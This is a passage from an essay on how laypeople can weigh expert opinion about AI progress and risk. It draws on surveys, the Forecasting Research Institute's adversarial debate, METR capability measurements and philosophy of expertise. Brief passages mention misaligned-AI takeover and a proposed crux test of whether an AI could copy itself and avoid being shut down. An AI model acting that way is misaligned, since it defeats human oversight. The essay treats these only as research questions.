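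Another reader, Jan, made the stronger charge that the organisers had produced an echo chamber. He said they had invited people partly for their beliefs, given them memos by some of the community's most central figures, polled them, and presented the results as agreement among leaders. He guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. The strongest agreement in the survey was about a danger that widely read memos had stressed, with 73% wanting more resources to go towards preventing people from using AI to seize power.

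An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading any, though the organiser did not have full data on this. Comparing early answers with late ones would help show how much the memos mattered, but it would not address the charge about who was invited. One reader suggested checking whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics of the prevailing view from each school of thought, such as campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers. That seems a better test than counting the schools represented.

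Some of the respondents' answers are hard to explain as a defence of their own work. On average, they leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, the danger most closely associated with their field. Only 15% put technical safety research among the areas that most needed significantly more resources. They agreed that the overall risk is serious but disagreed about its size, with estimates as high as 95%.

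Members of the community have close social ties and know one another's forecasts well, so their estimates are far from independent. In a discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, for example, one forecaster described their own dates as closer to Kokotajlo's for one milestone and to Eli Lifland's for another, then corrected this after thinking more carefully.

Safety researchers and people at AI companies don't always agree, even when they know each other. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a safety researcher gave that prediction about a 6% chance, and thanked Kokotajlo, Lifland and six others for their comments. The two communities also recruit from the same pool. One person at the summit complained that most safety fellowships act as internship programmes for the AI companies.

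The forecasters' best reply is that they publish numerical forecasts, revise them, and grade them, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did with "AI 2027". Lifland's median date for AI that outperforms top experts moved from 2031 to 2035 between April 2025 and January 2026, then moved much earlier again in November. A community that only amplified its own fears would be unlikely to move its dates later.

### Academic and public sceptics

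Sceptics of rapid progress have less in common than their opponents often assume. Some think language models lack something essential, a claim that is also part of the charge that the field is locked in. Others accept that current methods work but expect practical limits to slow progress.

虎嗅网 describes three such limits. Training runs and new data centres take months or years, each further improvement needs more experiments than the last, and outside subjects like mathematics, a computer often can't check whether an idea is right. The first is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how fast the whole can go. If a laboratory spent 80% of its time on coding and analysis and 20% waiting for training runs, it would work only five times as fast even if AI did the coding and analysis instantly.

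Incentives could sustain scepticism too. A professor who has publicly called a milestone impossible will be embarrassed if AI reaches it, and a well-known critic may lose an audience by changing sides. Researchers who work on rival methods gain if language models disappoint, and Chollet and LeCun also have a financial interest in that outcome through the companies they founded. Academic training may matter more than these incentives. Many engineers learn to trust evidence from existing systems, which makes them cautious about arguments over systems that haven't been built.

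Safety researchers often make a different charge, that sceptics have never studied the arguments they reject. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this with a survey that asked 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning how well they knew ideas from AI safety and from ordinary machine learning. About two-thirds of them were academics.

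| Idea | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Academics only |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight, or supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 70% |
| Logistic regression, a basic statistical method | 2% | 0% |
| Markov random fields, a more specialised statistical model | 41% | 44% |

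Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

The data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Teaching sceptics the term might therefore not change their minds. The sample also included about ten safety researchers, who naturally knew the terms and were worried.

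Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article. None clearly changed people's minds. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of whether ignorance causes scepticism, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments.

Most respondents were not dismissive of catastrophic risks. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, although 43% also agreed that people generally overstate them, and someone can consistently hold both views. Only about 10% of those invited responded, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to do so, which could have raised the 77%.

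The safety researchers unexpectedly agreed more than the academics or people in industry that existing methods can produce AGI. On a five-point scale of agreement, they averaged 3.57, compared with 2.40 for the academics and 2.29 for people in industry. There were few safety and industry respondents, but on this question the safety researchers agreed more closely with the leaders of AI companies than the ordinary industry engineers did.

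Sceptics can reply that people don't need to know a field's vocabulary to reject its premises, and that unfamiliarity can't explain why well-informed people still disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested the claim about unfamiliarity.

### A structured debate about risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the full report, "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk". In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical of the danger. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The concerned participants were all specialists recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

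The participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing online and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the outcome well.

At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Many participants said something other than the debate had changed their forecasts.

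The organisers also asked the two sides to find "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The answer would be expected to narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1.2 percentage points.

Part of the reason is mathematical. Suppose an alarming test result is 20 times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Someone who had put the chance of catastrophe at 20% should raise it to about 83%, and someone who had put it at 0.12% should raise it to about 2.3%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but they are now about 81 percentage points apart instead of 20.

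The two sides agreed on more than these figures suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, with severe harm including extinction and huge falls in population or well-being. They disagreed mostly about speed. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

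They also disagreed about how common dangerous goals would be in AI systems, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants noted that the arrival of humans had driven many less intelligent species to extinction. The sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

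Readers of the results drew opposite lessons from this. One argued that the motives were unequal, since safety researchers would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while a superforecaster would lose little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. Another replied that anyone predicting a break with the past needs a longer argument than someone who says it has never happened before. Both points are reasonable, but superforecasters also have a reputation for trusting historical patterns, and that habit led them to forecast AI's mathematical abilities poorly.

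The strongest evidence of social influence was that both groups found one crux highly informative, namely whether their own peers changed their minds about AI risk. This can be sensible, because a colleague who changes their mind has probably seen something important. But it also means that a few people's opinions could change many others' minds or keep them from changing.

### The spread of views in late 2026

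Disagreement over the speed of AI progress was still wide at the end of 2026. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They meant AI that a company would rather rely on alone than rely on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

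They reached similar dates by several methods. Extending the recent improvement in AI's judgement about which experiments to run gave the second half of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gave late 2027, and extending people's own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate of the current speed-up. The agreement is weaker evidence because several of the methods rely on METR's assessment of Anthropic or on Anthropic's own figures. If Anthropic's experience is unusual, those methods would all be wrong together.

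Others in the same community were more cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought that many were correcting forecasts they should have changed months before. Earlier in the year, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* had put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%, up from about 15%.

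Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that Google DeepMind had measured its own AI progress and found no significant speed-up. According to 虎嗅网, AI was making 91.3% of the company's code changes by September, but only 11.9% of its requests to merge new code needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI tested six models that month on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate the organisation.

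In November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a significant factor in the company's recent gains (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*).

The company's October and November statements could both be true, though a cynic could say that it was reassuring regulators with the first and impressing investors with the second. Suppose AI doubles the amount of work DeepMind's researchers get done, but each new improvement takes twice as much work as it did in the last generation. Progress would continue at the old speed, so the company would measure no speed-up, even though progress would have been half as fast without AI.

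### What a motive can show

Learning that someone has a motive for making a claim is a reason to give their word less weight, but not a reason to think the claim false. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is speeding up a company's research, and the company then says that it is. If the company would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 30% of the time when it was false, the outsider should now be 75% confident. If the company's motive is so strong that it would say so 90% of the time either way, its statement provides no evidence, and the outsider should stay at 50% rather than go lower.

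By the same reasoning, a statement against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight. *Pacing the Frontier* is therefore more informative than another announcement of a powerful product, if its signers really do stand to lose from slower development. But motives can't settle a question such as whether AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2027, because people on both sides have something to gain.

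Open disagreement between groups can make a debate look more diverse than it is. If three groups of 1,000 people each have a correlation of 0.5 between their members' errors, the formula for shared errors makes each group worth about two independent people. All 3,000 people are then worth about six, even if the groups share no errors with each other. Averaging the groups' forecasts doesn't solve this. At the end of the 2023 debate, for example, the average of the two medians was about 10%, which was half the concerned group's estimate and more than 80 times the sceptics'.

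Rival groups can also share an assumption that neither has reason to question. An essay on 虎嗅网 argues that people who fear AI will destroy humanity and people who want to build it as fast as possible both assume it is becoming an independent mind. The essay describes AI as a cultural technology that compresses and recombines what people have already made. New mathematical proofs suggest this description is incomplete, but they do not show that AI has aims of its own. Company staff and safety researchers could argue for years about how to control an independent mind without asking whether AI is becoming one.

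## How an outsider can judge a dominant view

People outside AI research usually can't judge its technical arguments, and examining motives doesn't help much because every group has them. But outsiders can learn a good deal about experts without mastering the subject. Philosophers have worked out what to look for, and psychologists have studied when experience makes people reliable.

### What a layperson can observe

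In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig argued that laypeople have to trust experts blindly, because they don't have the experts' reasons. In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman replied that a layperson can still have grounds for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than another's. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts make for their own views and against their rivals'
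- how many other experts agree with each of them
- their credentials, and what people who know the field think of them
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Laypeople can rarely check a technical argument, but they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman treats this as a modest sign of greater expertise, and warns that practised debaters can seem better informed than they are. An expert's interests are often easier to find out. In a 1999 comparison of research on new cancer drugs, 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to spot, because the other experts a layperson might consult have it too.

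Track records may be the best evidence of the five. Few people can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether there is one. A person who keeps getting such questions right must know something that others don't.

Goldman also explains why additional believers do not always strengthen the evidence for a claim. Suppose an expert would accept a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The expert's acceptance then multiplies the odds in the claim's favour by four. A disciple who always repeats the expert's opinion adds nothing, because the disciple would agree whether or not the expert was right. But suppose a colleague reads the expert's work critically, and would endorse the claim 90% of the time when it is true but only 45% of the time when the expert has made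 a mistake. The colleague's agreement doubles the odds, to eight times their original level, because the colleague had some chance of catching the error, even without running a separate experiment.

Philosophers have raised two objections to this reasoning. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that the principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that independence matters but doubts that laypeople can judge it. Scientists rely on one another all the time, and should, but it takes expertise in the field to know how much reliance is too much. For example, a biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and co-authors often cannot repeat each other's work.

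Levy notes that climate contrarians exploit this by accusing climate scientists of groupthink. Anyone can make the same accusation against any agreement among AI researchers, so on its own it should count for very little. Levy's pessimism seems excessive for simpler questions, though. A layperson may not be able to tell whether a field defers too much, but can often find out how many groups did the experiments.

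### Competence, honesty and answering critics

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more hopeful. She thinks anyone with a high-school education and web access can judge which scientists to trust by checking their competence, honesty and responsiveness to criticism.

Anderson ranks people's competence from laypeople, through scientists trained in other fields, to active researchers and the leaders of the field. People's opinions deserve much more weight once they regularly publish peer-reviewed work on the subject. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, faked data and misrepresenting opponents. People fail the test of responsiveness if they avoid peer review, refuse to share their data without good reason, or keep repeating a claim after someone has refuted it. For example, a critic of evolution says that no fossils show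 one species turning into another. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to the modern whale, and the critic repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can tell that the critic has not replied.

Anderson tried the method on global warming, using only what a quick web search would turn up. One result was a survey of climate papers in which 75% endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it.

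These tests are harder to apply to AI. The leading companies keep the details of their most capable systems secret, which looks like a failure to share methods, but their staff know those systems best. A layperson would have to decide whether a company was protecting a product or hiding a weakness. Credentials do not always help either. Levy notes that long-running disputes tend to have well-qualified people on both sides, and that a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences sided with those who spread doubt about climate change. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared computing's highest award but disagree about whether AI threatens humanity.

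Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until trustworthy experts reach a consensus. But Schipani observes in *Journalism and Public Trust in Science* that most science relevant to policy has not reached a robust consensus, so this advice would leave the public without guidance on most questions governments face.

### When knowledge is the best explanation

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller treats a consensus as something to explain. Experts may agree because they know something, but they may also have been lucky, share a bias or want to look united. In 1956, for example, leading American geneticists issued a joint report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and that the public could not cope with uncertainty.

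Miller argues that knowledge is the most likely explanation for a consensus that meets three conditions. The people who agree must share the same basic concepts and standards of evidence, which Miller calls social calibration. Several kinds of evidence must appear to support their view. They must also be socially diverse, with different backgrounds, employers and interests.

Social calibration is required because people can agree on wording without agreeing on what it means. At a 1994 United Nations conference on population, delegates endorsed terms such as "reproductive rights" that each country could interpret in its own way.

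Diversity alone is not enough, because different groups can make the same mistake for different bad reasons. For about thirty years, medical researchers believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, when the usual cause was a bacterium. Miller traces the error to several unrelated influences. A prominent scientist had published a supposed refutation of the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies earned more from long-term antacid treatment than they would have from a single course of antibiotics.

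Varied evidence is not enough to make a consensus trustworthy. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking is harmless, supported by population studies and chemical tests that appear to agree. Anyone who learned that tobacco companies had paid for all the studies would stop trusting the consensus.

Jacob Stegenga disputes the need for diversity. Miller writes in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* that Stegenga accepts that a diverse group is more likely to consider all the evidence, but thinks rigorous methods of assessment can prevent arbitrary interpretations without diversity. Too much diversity may even make interpretations harder to narrow down. In AI, the need for diversity seems to depend on the kind of claim. When a computer has checked a mathematical proof, the backgrounds of the people who believe it hardly matter. No comparably rigorous method exists for deciding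 whether a new design would work at a hundred times its present size, so the judges' backgrounds matter more.

The historian Naomi Oreskes judges a consensus mainly by how the community behind it argues. Undark's *Why Trust in Science Is Critical* (2019) reports her view that scientific knowledge deserves trust because it has "survived critical scrutiny". People with different experiences are more likely to notice one another's assumptions. In *Why Should We Trust Science?* (2019), Oreskes says the US National Academy of Sciences seeks a range of viewpoints when it chooses review panels, which scholars call the "balancing of bias". No community is perfectly open or diverse, so she treats trust as a matter of degree, as Technology and Society's *Book Review* explains.

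Kuykendall, another reviewer, notes that Oreskes draws on the philosopher Helen Longino, who set out rules for fair criticism within a science. Miller's survey of the field reports the objection that Longino's rules do not guarantee anyone will criticise a bad idea, and that scientists have made discoveries without following them. This objection also applies to Oreskes. Machine learning has plenty of public argument and fairly open conferences, but a critic who doubts a company's largest experiment usually can't afford to repeat it. The community may therefore satisfy most of Oreskes's conditions and still leave some important claims untested.

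### When experience makes people reliable

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started from opposite views of expert intuition. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who made excellent decisions in seconds. In a 2009 paper they agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The same signs must usually precede the same outcomes, and the person must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. A fire commander can learn to sense that a floor is about to give way, but a stock picker may feel just as confident with much less to learn from.

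A single job can include some judgements that get quick feedback and others that get none. A machine-learning engineer who suspects that a training run is failing will often find out within a day whether the suspicion was right. The same engineer may have a strong feeling about AI in the 2040s, but has never received any feedback on forecasts that far ahead.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor felt each patient's tongue without hand-washing in between, and so spread the disease. Something similar could happen in research. If a laboratory predicts that an unusual method will fail and therefore never gives it enough computing power, the prediction will always seem to come true.

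Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) shows how badly people can do when these conditions are missing. Starting in the 1980s, he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living. On average, the forecasts were hardly better than random guesses. Specialists were no more accurate about their own subject than well-read people from other fields, and simple rules that extended recent trends beat both. Forecasters who drew on many different ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

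The record on AI does not support the very broad conclusion that some philosophers draw from such findings. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and had concluded in an earlier paper that experts judging under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be right than novices, or even than chance. But in the 2022 forecasting tournament, experts and superforecasters both did much better than the public, though neither beat trend extrapolation. Tetlock's results are a better guide to forecasts about AI than to what researchers say about systems they can test.

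### Deciding before experts agree

Governments may have to act on AI before any of these tests gives a clear answer. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base their decisions on estimates of the chance of catastrophe. An insurer can calculate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics. Human extinction through AI has no past cases and no comparable theory, so estimates of its probability come from personal judgement. Nobody can check whether forecasters are well calibrated about an event that could happen only once. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a state that restricts people's freedom owes those people reasons they can examine. They prefer policies that would do some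 good across a wide range of risk estimates.

This is a strong argument against treating 10% and 20% as measurements, but a weaker one for ignoring the risk. A government that takes no precautions is also relying on an estimate, namely that the danger is small or distant, and that estimate has no better foundation.

Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger but has some sympathy with their position. Cotra compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are informative. Strict rules of evidence slow science down, but they let people with very different starting assumptions eventually agree. For example, Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much the planet would warm because of carbon dioxide from human activity, and anything like a scientific consensus took roughly eighty years to form. Cotra guesses that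 relaxing the rules would be more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to careful regulation of AI.

Researchers may not have eighty years to reach a consensus on AI. Cotra thinks that science's cautious norms "have a serious chance of getting us killed" here, because AI systems change faster than researchers can study them. She wants research to speed up without loosening its standards. People used to argue about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run unsupervised, and all three have happened. Rapid progress also gives researchers more to test. Cotra thinks there is a chance that a consensus firm enough to justify serious technical standards will form in time, though it would be less solid than the one on tobacco. One reader asked how large that chance was, which anyone deciding whether to wait would need to know.

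In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) examines the view that AI will soon automate AI research, become far more capable than any human and transform the world within years. He favours what he calls responsible scepticism. A responsible sceptic accepts the measured progress and does not assume that human abilities are beyond machines, but demands strong evidence before predicting the fastest change in history. However, Williams knows of no decisive sceptical argument, so he thinks sceptics must allow that the enthusiasts may be right. He also thinks the best sceptical arguments cast doubt only on how fast and how far AI will go, not on its direction.

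This distinction is useful because some decisions depend on speed much more than others. If AI automates most research in 15 years rather than three, a rushed emergency plan would look foolish, but training people to test AI systems would still have been worthwhile.

Sarma and colleagues offer a way to prepare without agreeing on a probability. They recommend treating early AGI the way military planners treat an attack they think unlikely, which they still plan for if it would do enough harm. Governments would also name in advance the events that should make them reconsider, such as AI finishing software projects of several weeks unaided, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. People with very different forecasts could accept the same triggers, but the second depends on figures that only the companies can collect and may not want to publish.

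People who fully agreed on the facts could still disagree about what to do. Kuykendall reports that Ottmar Edenhofer and Martin Kowarsch raise an objection of this kind to Oreskes, noting that the Trump administration accepted climate science but rejected policies to limit warming.

### Six checks

The list below combines these ideas. The checks that take least time come first.

1. Find the exact claim and its date. Read the survey question or the description of the test instead of the headline. Note whether the claim is about what exists now, which methods will work, how fast progress will be or what society should do. This check can mislead if people use the same word, such as "AGI", for different things.

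2. Ask whether these experts have had a chance to learn the answer to this kind of question. Look for repeated predictions with known results, and see whether they beat a simple trend. A good record over months may not carry over to decades, and some predictions help to make themselves come true.

3. Count the separate pieces of evidence. Find out how many groups did their own experiments and whether they used different methods. It is easy to mistake ordinary trust between colleagues for herding, or to miss an assumption that lies behind very different experiments.

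4. Find out who answered, who is missing and what they stand to gain. Surveys usually report response rates and employers, and many papers list their funding. A reader who looks for motives only on one side will find them there.

5. Read the best critic, then look for a reply that deals with the criticism. A fluent answer may still be wrong, and silence may only mean that nobody noticed the critic.

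6. Work out the cost of being wrong in each direction. Write down what would happen if one trusted the view and it was false, and if one ignored it and it was true. This check helps with decisions but says nothing about whether the view is correct, and a sufficiently frightening outcome can seem to justify any precaution.

One serious failure, such as a survey question that respondents understood differently, can matter more than passing the other five checks, so the results do not add up to a score.

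### Applying the checks to the limits of scaling

In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But respondents who understood "current approaches" differently could give opposite answers even if they expected the same future, so the result does poorly on Miller's condition of social calibration. Another problem is that the result is more than a year and a half old.

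Respondents have had few chances to learn how to make such a forecast. It concerns systems larger than anyone has built. Most researchers got this kind of judgement wrong in the cases from AI's past.

The evidence for the claim is more varied than the single percentage shows. LeCun, Sutton and Chollet each doubt language models for a different reason, and Chollet's doubts led to a test, though AI has since done well on it. But the percentage doesn't show how many respondents had examined any of these arguments.

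The survey included many academics and specialists in rival methods, and different influences could have pushed them towards the same answer, as with the ulcer researchers. A survey of staff at the largest AI companies would have the opposite problem, because their employers have invested heavily in scaling.

The best objection to the majority's doubts about scaling is the mathematics that AI produced in 2026. Someone who still doubts scaling can answer it by arguing that mathematics is unusually easy to check, but not by repeating a list of things that models could not do in 2023.

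How far to rely on this survey also depends on the consequences of being wrong, because "unlikely" could mean a 5% chance or a 35% chance. An investor might reasonably put some money into other methods because of the survey. But a government would be unwise to ignore AGI because of it, since even a 10% chance would justify some planning.

The survey is moderate evidence that progress will need new ideas as well as larger models. Developers have already added several such ideas.

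### Applying the checks to a measured capability

In May 2026 METR estimated that a new Anthropic model could complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a human expert about 3.1 hours. This claim is much more exact because it covers one kind of work and gives a failure rate. It does not mean that the model can do three hours of a lawyer's or a nurse's job. Williams cites METR's finding that the length of tasks models can complete half the time has doubled every three to four months since 2024. If the length they can complete 80% of the time grew equally fast, it would have reached between 10 and 16 hours by early December. The May figure is therefore better read as a minimum for today's best models.

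Kahneman and Klein's conditions hold fairly well here. The people who run these tests can see whether a program works, and they repeat the tests with each new model. They still have to choose the tasks and estimate how long a human would need.

An outsider can also check the claim against several other sources. Developers publish results on their own tests, programmers report how the models perform at work, and a layperson with access to the model can give it a job and look at the result. These sources are only partly independent, because many tests contain similar tidy, self-contained problems. A model that does well on all these tests could still struggle with a large, badly documented program.

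AI companies gain from impressive scores. METR has less of a stake because it does not sell the models, but it often needs the companies' permission to study them closely. It has also published results that embarrassed enthusiasts, including the 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI. That trial is also the best criticism of the claim, because it showed that a model can pass tests without saving anyone time. METR responded by running another study with newer tools and openly described why its design had stopped working, which Anderson would count as responsiveness.

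The harm an error does depends on how the model is used. A failure rate of one task in five is tolerable when the model drafts code for a person at a company to review, but not when it changes a hospital's patient-records system unsupervised.

The claim passes most of the checks if it is limited to a certain kind of software task. It would do worse as a prediction of when programmers will lose their jobs, which depends on many things METR did not measure.

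### AI systems as forecasters

A layperson can now also ask an AI system for a forecast. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup that was under way in August. He works with a company that makes one such agent, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He warns that the contests are more like exhibition matches than strict comparisons. By November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equaled or surpassed the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election.

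The main advantage of AI forecasters is the amount of research they can do. One agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for a single question. De Neufville says that an AI system can do in half an hour what would take him a week. A person who could never afford a team of superforecasters can now ask an AI system for a second opinion on almost anything.

Traditional questions suit both these systems and human forecasters because they have clear answers, often within months, and similar events have happened before. Policymakers usually need answers to different questions, such as how a licensing law would change the chance of an accident. According to Alexander, AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was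 still behind the best superforecasters.

Causal questions are harder still. Suppose a forecast shows that accidents are more common where governments license AI. Licensing might cause accidents, or governments might introduce it because accidents have already happened. A forecaster can try to separate these explanations by considering many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for a computer. Nobody can observe what would have happened in the real world under the other policy, so researchers at the institute are using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on. Success in the game would be encouraging, but it would not show that the method works on real governments.

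AI forecasters have so far predicted AI progress poorly. Alexander writes that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem before the end of the year, and it did so in September. This miss proves little by itself, but it is more worrying as part of a series of underestimates.

Agreement among several AI systems may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Many of them probably rely on the same few language models and the same news, including the same human forecasts. Asking one system a hundred times mostly shows how consistent it is. It is more useful to ask for its reasons, the past cases it used and the evidence that would change its answer, because a person can check some of those. No one yet has a set of known outcomes for testing either AI systems or experts on questions such as when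 AGI will arrive.
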